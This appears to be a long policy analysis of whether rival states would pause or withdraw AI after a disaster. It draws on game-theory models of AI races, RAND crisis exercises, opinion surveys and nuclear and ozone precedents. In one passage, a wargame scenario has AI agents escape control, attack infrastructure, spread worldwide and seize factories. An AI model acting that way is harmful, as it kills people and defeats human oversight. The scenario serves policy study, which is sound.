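At parity, q is 0.5. With W = 1, S = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5. A state then joins a mutual pause once C reaches about 1.6, but pauses alone only once C reaches about 8.9. The table repeats the calculation for other settings. Its figures come from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper. Two intermediate lines of the paper's algebra contain minor errors, but its payoff function gives the same thresholds.

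| Setting | State | Joins a mutual pause at C = | Pauses alone at C = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Either | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Either | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Parity, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Either | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Gap 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Frontrunner | Any | 1.4 |
| Gap 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Stopping alone is so much harder at parity because a state gives up much of its chance of winning but reduces the risk of catastrophe only a little. When two equal states race, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses alone, its chance of winning falls to 18%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12%, because the other state is still racing and will probably win. If both pause, the chance of catastrophe falls to zero.

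When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the equal states are in a trust game, and the trust they need falls sharply as C rises. At a C of 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. At 3 the figure is 48%, and at 5 it is 20%. A state that comes to see lost control as somewhat worse than it thought may therefore accept much weaker assurances from its rival.

Greater uncertainty makes both pausing alone and pausing together easier, because extra speed brings less benefit. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes them easier, so the doubts about decisive military superiority matter directly in the model.

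A capability gap can lead the frontrunner to pause alone. At a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both states behave alike. If it pauses alone, it still wins 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%, so it is willing to do this once C reaches about 1.4. The laggard raises its own chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the frontrunner pauses, and it refuses even a mutual pause until C reaches about 3.6. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, only the frontrunner pauses. Above 3.6 both pause, and neither has to trust the other, because the frontrunner would pause anyway.

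This goes against the common assumption that the United States, being ahead, would lose too much by stopping. In the model, a clear leader is the state most able to stop alone, while two equal rivals are the most likely to need an agreement. If C is below 3.6, however, the laggard uses the leader's pause to try to take the lead, rather than stopping too out of relief.

No one knows how large actual leaders think C is. Roussel and colleagues infer that it is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows more concern, but it does not measure C, which compares lost control with the value of winning. That comparison plays no role in some models. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, the threshold for deploying AGI does not depend on how bad the shared disaster would be.

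In the formulas, a single number, S, sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it brings. If the risk from racing doubles to 30%, the formulas also make racing faster, and at parity the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to about 21. If the added danger brought no added speed, the threshold would instead fall to about 3.1. An incident can reveal a danger without speeding up anyone's research, so any estimate of how a frightening incident changes the incentives needs to treat danger and speed separately.

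### What changes when the rivals can respond

In a one-move game, nobody can punish a cheat. But governments can watch each other for years and change course, and Abraham and colleagues extend their model to allow for this.

If countries repeat a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, neither has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has a reason to do so in the one before, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows which round is the last, both may hold back throughout, because each expects the other to respond to acceleration by accelerating permanently. This threat works only if the countries care enough about the future. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so a country that gets there first has no punishment to fear.

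The earlier example with a shared cost of 1 was a prisoner's dilemma played once. Now suppose the two countries play it in rounds, with a 10% chance that AGI arrives in each round, and ordinary AI earns them the same income at either pace. A country that keeps to the baseline expects 6. If it cheats, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before the rival reacts, which is worth 6.6, and a 90% chance that both end up accelerating, which is worth 5. Cheating therefore yields an expected 5.16, less than the baseline, so restraint is stable. It would break down only if the chance of AGI arriving within the round were above 62.5%.

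In practice, a round lasts as long as the rival needs to notice the cheating and respond. If a country can spot a secret project within a month, a month of undetected work will usually pose little threat to it. If it would learn of the project only when the finished system appeared, the two countries are effectively playing the game with one move again.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion about detection from a different model. Two AI firms can change their speed at any time, and a safety line, such as the state of alignment research, advances more slowly than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm passes the line, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, so the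 result depends on what the firms expect of each other.

Under pacing, the leading firm goes a chosen distance past the safety line, then pauses until the safety line or its rival catches up, while the firm behind keeps racing. As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader can benefit from stopping while its rival continues, here because the most advanced system creates all the danger.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, pacing at the safety line makes them grow by 5%, and the risk is constant once the line is crossed, two equal firms are better off pacing together when the risk of disaster exceeds about 5% a year. Pacing may still be unstable, because a firm that broke away would also gain at its rival's expense. Breaking away is more attractive if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because the firm that does so can build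 a larger lead before its rival responds. The model assumes that firms care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to the United States and China.

Repeated interaction can support an agreement by letting each side watch the other, but it also gives each side more chances to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models the two countries as rivals that can sabotage each other. In this model, repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

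### Why the results do not carry over directly to withdrawal

None of these models includes the decision to switch off AI already in use. In the RAND model, the restrained country keeps developing AGI at its ordinary pace. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses keeps developing as safely as possible and may still win, so two states that "pause" at parity each have a 50% chance of building superintelligence first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pause keep their existing systems and the profits from them. If those systems are already past the safety line, they keep creating risk during the pause. This fits the hospital agents well, but firms in the model cannot reduce a capability they already have.

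Abraham and colleagues also combine the gains from developing AI with those from adopting it, and suggest that future work could separate the two. They cite evidence that the United States may concentrate on building the most advanced models while China concentrates on spreading their use. If so, a joint withdrawal could hurt China more than a joint pause would, and the symmetrical payoffs in the tables would be misleading.

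Other simplifications apply to both pauses and withdrawals. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third or fourth competitor would make a stable pause harder to achieve. They also note that a government in a four-year election cycle may choose differently from one that plans decades ahead. Real rivals also don't know each other's payoffs, and two governments may look at the same evidence and disagree about the danger.

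A joint withdrawal is in some ways harder than a joint pause. If one country cheats on a pause, its gains come mainly in the future, but during a withdrawal the country that keeps its promise also loses income and services every day. Checking may also be harder. Katzke and Futerman expect treaties on AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart and inspectors would learn too much about both. They are hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence because a project to build it would stand out and nothing would depend on it yet. Agents in hospitals, banks and power grids would not stand out, and those services would already depend on them.

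But a broken promise to withdraw is easier to survive. If the government discovers that its rival's hospital agents are still running, it can switch its own back on, provided that it has kept them ready. It loses only the ground its rival gained in the weeks they were off. Ash's argument that a betrayed country cannot respond depends on the rival winning everything at once, and few of the services in a hospital or a bank could give a rival such a victory.

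## Whether a disaster weakens or strengthens the pressure to continue

The fourth premise of the argument is that a disaster does not change the incentives enough to alter the decision. This is easy to doubt, because a government that has just seen AI kill people will probably fear it more, and a country that fears AI enough should at least be willing to join a mutual stop. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, the finance researcher David Tan argues that greater fear might not slow a race. He concludes that a disaster would not slow a race to AGI by itself and might even speed it up.

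### A danger that cancels out

In Tan's model, two countries compete to deploy AGI, and the race ends when one of them does. That country is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the economic value of AGI.
- I is the cost of deploying it, which only the leader pays.
- π (pi) is the chance that the AGI is safe.
- D is what a catastrophe costs each country if the AGI is not safe.
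- S is the follower's share of V. (In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* the same letter stood for safety.)

The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs include the loss (1 − π)D, because an unsafe AGI harms both countries whoever deployed it. When a country compares leading with following, it subtracts one payoff from the other and this loss cancels out. Leading is better once V is above

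I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe has no effect on this trigger. It does affect whether deploying is worthwhile on its merits, meaning that the leader comes out better off than if nobody had deployed. For that, V has to be above

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π)

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deploying costs 1, and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The last column of the table shows the harm to both countries.

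| Cost of a catastrophe (D) | Trigger for deploying first | Value that justifies deploying for the leader | Value that justifies deploying for both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 13.75 | 26.25 |

If AGI is worth 2 and D is 10, the leader's expected payoff is −1.4 and the follower's is −2. Both countries would get 0 if neither deployed. Each deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Tan calls the range between the trigger and the leader's own threshold the "suicide region". A disaster that raises D from 10 to 50 makes this range much wider but leaves the trigger at 1.25.

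Two of the paper's proofs contain errors, though neither changes this conclusion. According to the paper, the suicide region exists when

D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I) ÷ (1 − π)

But this does not follow from the two thresholds. Comparing them gives

D > SI ÷ ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

which does not contain V. When S is 0, any shared catastrophe creates a suicide region, however small it is. When the follower gets 10% of the value, D has to be above 0.625 in the example. The other error is a reversed sign. The paper subtracts the leader's threshold from the trigger and claims that the result grows with D, when it actually falls. The region still widens, as the paper says.

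### If the rival might wait

The danger cancels out only because the model assumes that the rival will deploy if the country waits. Tan says he treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race has begun. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back can expect both sides to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war counts fully against striking first.

Now suppose the country thinks that its rival might wait too. Let p be the chance that the rival deploys if the country does not. With S at 0, the trigger becomes

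(I + (1 − p)(1 − π)D) ÷ π

This formula extends Tan's model and does not appear in his paper. The table applies it to the same example.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (p) | Trigger if D = 10 | Trigger if D = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 3.75 | 13.75 |

The size of the catastrophe, D, matters even if there is only a 10% chance that the rival would wait. If AGI is worth 2 and D is 10, the country should deploy when it is more than 70% sure that its rival would deploy anyway. If D is 50, it has to be more than 94% sure. A worse catastrophe therefore makes deploying harder to justify, unless the country is almost certain that its rival would deploy anyway.

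A disaster may also change p. If only one country knows about an incident, it has no new reason to expect restraint from its rival. If both saw the incident and each knows that the other did, each may think the other is more likely to wait. A shared incident could therefore slow a race more than an equally frightening one that one side kept secret.

Tan describes one case in which the danger of AGI can again affect a country's decision about whether to deploy it. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leading country can judge AGI on its merits. But he expects this restraint to end when the lagging country learns that its rival has almost finished. The lagging country might then deploy an unsafe system of its own to avoid defeat.

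Tan supports his result by pointing out that the United States and China accelerated AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of existential risk. This fits his model, but leaders may not have believed the warnings. If so, a disaster could change their behaviour by making the danger credible.

A disaster could also lead governments to change the rules. Tan thinks this is the main way a warning shot could work, and he suggests two changes. One is to require whoever deploys AGI to set aside a large sum beforehand, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader can lose this money, so it does not cancel out. In the example, a liability of 10 raises the trigger from 1.25 to 3.75, and a liability of 20 raises it to 6.25. The other is to share the prize. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of the value would also raise the trigger to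 6.25. Two rival states could adopt either rule only by agreement.

### Whose system failed

So far, both countries have considered their systems equally safe. After a disaster they may disagree about this, especially if it happened in only one of them. When the two systems differ in safety and S is 0, Tan's trigger becomes

(I − D × (own π − rival's π)) ÷ own π

The table shows the trigger for a country that initially believed both systems were 80% safe and still expects its rival to deploy. Tan's paper gives the formula but not these figures.

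| What the country believes after the disaster | Own π | Rival's π | Trigger if D = 5 | Trigger if D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Both systems are less safe | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Only the rival's system is less safe | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Only its own system is less safe | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.14 | 2.86 |

If the country concludes that both systems are less safe, it becomes slightly more reluctant to deploy, because it is less likely to end up with a working AGI. D still has no effect.

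If the country blames only the rival's system, it becomes more eager to deploy as the danger grows, because it believes that deploying first can prevent the deployment of a more dangerous system. At a D of 10, the trigger falls to 0, so the country would deploy an AGI with no economic value just to stop its rival from going first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". He sees the same reasoning in AI companies, citing Amodei's case for staying at the frontier to influence safety standards and Elon Musk's decision to found xAI as a corrective to other developers.

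The last row of the table shows the opposite effect, which Tan does not discuss. A country that blames its own system has a reason to let a safer rival go first, and this reason gets stronger as D increases. A government might find this hard to accept in practice, because the formula gives the follower 0 if the leader's AGI is safe, which leaves out the fear of living under a rival's power. If the country counted a safe victory by its rival as a loss of 2.5, the trigger in the bottom-right cell would fall from 2.86 to 0.

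The same disaster could therefore slow the country where it happened and speed up its rival. In the hospital example, officials in the rival state might say that their own system is safe. They could be right if their agents use a different model or have stricter limits on what they can prescribe. But if both countries built their agents in much the same way, the rival may only have been lucky so far.

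The country that suffered the disaster may also blame something other than its own technology, such as sabotage or a careless operator. A simulation in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* combined a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory with signs of foreign interference. In a case like that, each country could conclude that its own system was safer. An investigation that both sides trusted could prevent this by tracing the fault to a method they both use.

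### When a disaster reveals danger or power

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives fear a larger role than Tan's model does. A state that pauses and still wins avoids the catastrophe, so the cost of lost control, C, affects its decision even if its rival races. The paper's model can also show what happens if a disaster convinces two equal states that racing is twice as dangerous as they thought.

The table assumes that the winner takes all and that technological uncertainty is 0.1. It uses the paper's formulas, though the paper does not make this comparison. The final column shows how sure a state with a C of 2 must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too.

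| Chance that a racing winner loses control | Joins a mutual pause at C = | Pauses alone at C = | Confidence needed at C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, before the disaster | 1.6 | 8.9 | 79% |
| 30%, and racing also becomes faster | 0.6 | 21 | 40% |
| 30%, and racing is as fast as before | 0.3 | 3.1 | 12% |

The middle row uses the formulas as published, which tie risk to speed. If a state pauses alone, its chance of winning falls from 18% to 5%, so pausing alone gets harder even though the danger has doubled.

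The bottom row usually describes a disaster better, since a week of wrong doses and frozen payments does not speed up anyone's research. In this case both thresholds fall. If the disaster also led a state to raise its estimate of C from 2 to 4, that state would pause even if its rival kept racing.

Some disasters would also make AI look more powerful. If AI agents accidentally shut down a city's electricity, military planners may infer that similar agents could do it on purpose. They might want such agents, or fear that the rival will get them first. With the trigger of 1.25 from the first example above, a country that valued AGI at 1 would not deploy it, but would do so if a disaster persuaded it that AGI was worth 2.

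### Services that are already running

Both models cover systems that have not yet been deployed. Once a service is in use, the country has already paid to deploy it, so Tan's trigger falls to 0. If the danger still cancelled out, a government would keep any service worth more than its running costs, however dangerous it was.

But the danger cancels out only if the rival's systems would cause the same harm anyway. Under the rule for withdrawing AI, a country benefits from stopping alone if s × H > A + R, where s is the share of the harm it averts by doing so. Tan in effect assumes that s is 0, in which case no disaster could raise H enough to make stopping alone worthwhile.

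At any higher value of s, a bad enough disaster can change the decision. Suppose the absolute loss from withdrawing is still 40 and the relative loss 50. If s is 0.6, a country should withdraw alone once it expects more than 150 in harm. If s is 0.05, because the rival's agents could cause nearly all the harm by themselves, that threshold rises to 1,800. For hospital agents that endanger only patients at home, s is close to 1 and the threshold is about 90. A disaster should therefore affect a government's decision to withdraw faulty hospital agents much more than its decision to pause a race to AGI.

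### What officials did in crisis exercises

Real officials may not reason like the countries in these models, and they would have to decide quickly with poor information. RAND studied how they might do so in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials, including former deputy secretaries. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group spent two hours acting as the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security.

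The exercise began with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

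The participants' preferred response depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. The same deaths and damage could therefore lead to confrontation or cooperation with China. Participants in all four runs wanted a back channel to China ready before such a crisis.

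All four groups also wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected. This is some of the most direct evidence on withdrawal, as opposed to a pause. Smith and colleagues report mostly practical obstacles. Participants doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown and did not know which systems were most at risk. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines. They also worried about the social and economic effects. Rivalry mattered mainly because China or another state might take advantage of the crisis, so participants asked for ways to deter an attack.

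Some measures seemed worthwhile whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could therefore begin a partial withdrawal before it knew whether its rival was involved.

However, at least some participants in every run wanted to keep developing AI throughout the crisis, because they expected to need it for defence against further AI attacks. These participants also saw the disaster as a reason to withdraw some AI. A government could do both by switching off the infected systems while its laboratories went on training new models.

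The exercise probably made a shutdown look easier to justify than it often would be. In the story, the systems were already killing people, and the rogue agents threatened every country. The participants also did not have to live with the consequences of their choices. No Chinese team took part, and the report describes the discussions without counting how many people held each view.

A later RAND exercise produced less agreement about restricting AI. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), whose report is also called *Infinite Potential*, ran it ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether restricting AI models would be more useful than focusing on the people who might misuse them. They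 also saw security as conflicting with scientific and commercial progress. The capability they most wanted was better surveillance for biological threats. Participants may have agreed less in this exercise because the virus scenario had human culprits, whom they could blame instead of the AI.

### What the public might accept

A government that stopped alone would also have to justify the decision to its public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries it surveyed. People who considered AI a high risk were more supportive, which suggests that a disaster could increase support. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show how opinions would change after a disaster. Supporting regulation in general is also much easier than accepting it while a rival does nothing.

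Research on climate policy has tested this kind of willingness more directly. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) analysed a World Bank poll of 16 countries and found that 86% of respondents wanted their country to act whether or not others agreed to. The figure was 73% in the United States and 96% in China. Just 8% wanted their country to act only if others did. The question may have encouraged agreement by asking whether a country would have a "responsibility" to act. But in a more neutrally worded poll of Europeans and Americans, 79% similarly favoured doing as much as possible even if others did less.

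Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 American adults what the United States should do if other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100 (a large increase in American use) to 100 (a large cut). The average was 53 when other countries kept their use steady. It rose to 64 when others made small cuts and to more than 70 when they made large ones. But support for American cuts did not fall when others used more fossil fuel. Some respondents wanted the United States to cut less in response, but about as many wanted it to cut more to make up for the others.

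The respondents came from an online service and leaned Democratic, though the pattern was similar among Republicans. Each person answered all five versions of the question, which may have led some to give consistent answers. Still, the results suggest that a rival's refusal to join does not necessarily end support for acting alone.

Opinions about weapons seem to depend more on rivals. Charli Carpenter reports in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that most Americans in her 2013 survey, including most of the military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz describes an experiment that found similar opposition when respondents had no further information. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, for example to protect American troops.

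The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in a student newspaper, quotes Horowitz as saying that people's moral qualms "go away" when adversaries are already developing and using such weapons. The article does not give the size of this effect, and Horowitz used a convenience sample, so his results may not represent the whole country. Carpenter also objects that describing the weapons favourably is not a good way to measure people's moral views. This objection matters less here, because politicians would probably use the same kinds of arguments to sway the public after a disaster.

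The difference between the two subjects may come from what the rival gains. A country that burns more coal worsens climate change for everyone, but the coal does not help it win a war. An adversary with autonomous weapons is a direct threat. By this comparison, hospital agents are more like climate policy, because a foreign hospital's use of AI does not endanger patients at home. Research on superintelligence or military AI is more like the weapons case. Voters might therefore accept the withdrawal of faulty hospital agents but oppose a pause in the most advanced research. A politician who wanted to keep the hospital agents running would have a reason to present them as part of a contest with China.

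The rival's public matters too, if its government pays attention to public opinion. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions. A government's unconditional promises to act increased support abroad for ambitious policies, but promises to act only if others did were not found to increase it. If people respond to AI in the same way, a government that withdrew dangerous systems without waiting for its rival might do more to win over the rival's public than one that offered to stop only if the rival did too.

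## Agreements between rivals after earlier crises

A government that is unwilling to stop alone can ask its rival to stop as well. Since the 1950s, rival states have reached several agreements after events that frightened them both. Some of these agreements require states to tell others about a danger or help them deal with it, while others require states to stop doing something. A joint pause or withdrawal of AI would be of the second kind, so a quick agreement to share information is weak evidence that rivals would also agree to stop.

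### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died. Fear of fallout then fed an influential worldwide movement against nuclear tests (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study whether a state could test nuclear weapons in secret. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The three governments opened talks on a permanent ban that October.

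The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hurried to test more nuclear bombs before their talks on a test ban began in 1958. Partly for this reason, their tests more than doubled from 55 in 1957 to 116 in 1958, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. In 1959 and 1960 they carried out none. The two superpowers had stopped testing, which their armed forces valued highly, without a treaty or inspectors. This was a pause in testing rather than a withdrawal of their existing weapons, which stayed in service.

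The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to end the moratorium on nuclear testing, arguing that it delayed new weapons and endangered national security, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, faced similar pressure from his own military. On August 30, 1961, his government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded three bombs within a week. President Kennedy then ordered underground tests. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, which it could hardly have done without preparing during the moratorium.

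The two governments disagreed about why the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. In a statement on the day of the announcement, the White House (1961) accused it of using the Berlin crisis as a pretext. Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin later said the United States was ahead in weapons and his country could not let it keep that advantage. His explanation may have been propaganda, but it fits the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which the state that is behind is harder to keep in a joint pause. The moratorium also left out France, an American ally, which tested three bombs in 1960.

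Rivalry helped to end the testing moratorium, but it did not prevent two hostile states from both stopping all tests for nearly three years without a binding agreement. However, no single disaster led to the moratorium. It began more than four years after the accident in the Pacific, and by then a long public campaign had made testing politically damaging.

### The Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

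In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev had to communicate through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how quickly the two governments then dealt with these delays. The United States proposed a direct link that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and they signed an agreement on June 20.

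The official background to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) shows that both governments had already included better communications in their disarmament proposals in 1962. But the Soviet Union had treated this as part of a much larger disarmament programme that the two sides could not agree on. The Cuban missile crisis helped to separate this easy measure from the larger programme, and the Soviet Union accepted the communications link by itself.

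Under the hotline agreement, each government had to keep its end of the link working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The two governments exchanged teleprinters and shared the cost of renting the cable. Neither promised to send any messages, so the agreement did not even oblige them to inform each other.

During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, American and Soviet leaders exchanged 20 messages over the hotline. President Johnson used some of them to reassure Moscow that he was trying to restrain Israel, while the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used it to threaten military action. Miller concludes that such a channel can calm a crisis or inflame it, depending on what leaders send. The same caution applies to the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

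Less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both mentioned the need for progress on arms control in their letters at the end of the Cuban crisis. Burr and Montford think the danger made each side more interested in a test ban.

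But the Cuban missile crisis was only one cause of the treaty. The United States had proposed a limited ban in 1959 and 1961, and it presented a joint draft with Britain in August 1962, two months before the crisis. Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until late spring 1963, more than half a year after the crisis. By then he may also have wanted to isolate China, which was developing its own bomb and opposed the treaty.

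The three governments allowed underground tests to continue because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later considered eight to ten enough. Kennedy was willing to discuss five or six. The Soviets usually offered two or three, and by July 1963 they had withdrawn that offer. They believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had once suggested two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Nobody had brought an interpreter to the conversations.

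Both sides also had military reasons to resist a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". The US Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors and let the United States keep testing underground. Negotiators finished the text within ten days of starting the final round of talks.

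The United States and the Soviet Union lost little of their ability to develop weapons under the treaty. Together they conducted 226 tests from 1954 to 1958, before the moratorium, and 304 from 1964 to 1968, the treaty's first five full years. The later tests were all underground. The Soviet total was 75 in each period. Underground tests cost more, and the National Security Archive (2013) describes some that released radioactive material across borders. Even so, about two thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after 1963.

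Still, the treaty reduced a serious danger to public health, because the two superpowers permanently stopped testing in the atmosphere. By its fiftieth anniversary it had 124 parties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. France and China refused to sign and exploded 69 more bombs in the atmosphere. An AI treaty could have similar limits if it banned the most alarming way of developing a capability but allowed another, or if it left out a third country with a strong AI industry.

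### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Accidents at nuclear power stations are closer to the hospital example than weapons tests are, because governments had to decide what to do about a technology people already relied on. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though little radioactive material escaped. The United States reformed its safety rules, and American power companies set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. Japan's delegate recalled in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987) that his government had treated the accident as a serious warning and set up a committee on reactor safety. The agency began offering voluntary safety reviews in 1982. But there was no treaty, and since the accident had harmed no other country, few governments saw a need for one.

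The explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union on April 26, 1986, spread radioactive fallout across Europe. The Soviet government disclosed the accident nearly three days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions, one on notifying other states of an accident and one on assisting the country that suffers it. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately, as the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported.

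Governments could move so fast because much of the preparation was already done. Experts drafted both texts in four weeks at the IAEA, which already had members from both Cold War blocs. They based the notification convention on 1984 guidelines that the Soviet Union had helped write.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify other countries "forthwith" if an accident may release radioactive material across a border and endanger people there. The state must also supply information such as the accident's time, place and likely cause. For other nuclear accidents, a state may notify its neighbours but does not have to.

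Several governments wanted countries to report more kinds of accident. The Netherlands proposed including every accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, even if the radiation stayed within the country's borders. Others wanted to include accidents with nuclear weapons. The conference left these proposals for later discussion. India's delegate blamed the omission of weapons on the defence services of certain countries. The five nuclear powers promised to report weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour, but this was voluntary, whereas reporting reactor accidents had become a duty.

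It is also unclear whether the convention would have ended the Soviet silence sooner. The head of the Soviet delegation claimed his government had not realised how large the accident was or that the radiation would leave the country. If so, officials might have thought they had no duty to report the accident. The same problem could arise with AI if a government had to notify others only when it expected an incident to cross its borders.

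Neither convention required anyone to close a reactor. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said at the time that there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among its members. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986) declared that nuclear power would remain an important source of energy and that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants. Austria thought the first statement ignored disagreement among the members, but it joined the consensus.

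The Soviet Union modified its other Chernobyl-type reactors and kept them running. It also restarted the three surviving reactors at Chernobyl, the last of which ran until 2000. Some countries later gave up nuclear power on their own, but the conventions didn't require it.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety came closer to creating a duty to withdraw. It says states should plan to close existing reactors they cannot make safe enough, though they may consider their energy needs when deciding the date. Under a similar rule for AI, a country might be able to delay shutting down faulty agents because its hospitals depended on them.

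In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet the IAEA's members agreed only on a voluntary action plan. One reason may be that much of the radioactive material blew over the Pacific rather than other countries. Another may be that the most obvious duties, to notify and assist, already existed.

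### The ozone hole and COVID-19

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for years. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Its members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had to reduce their production and consumption of CFCs. The members later tightened the limits, and the world has since phased out 98% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it used in 1990.

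COVID-19 killed far more people than any of the other events, but governments took much longer to agree on a response. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted it in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. It covers pandemic preparation and the sharing of medical supplies. Each country still decides on its own lockdowns and travel bans, and the WHO cannot force a government to comply. The United States did not take part. Arguments between Washington and Beijing over the origin of the virus had already made cooperation difficult.

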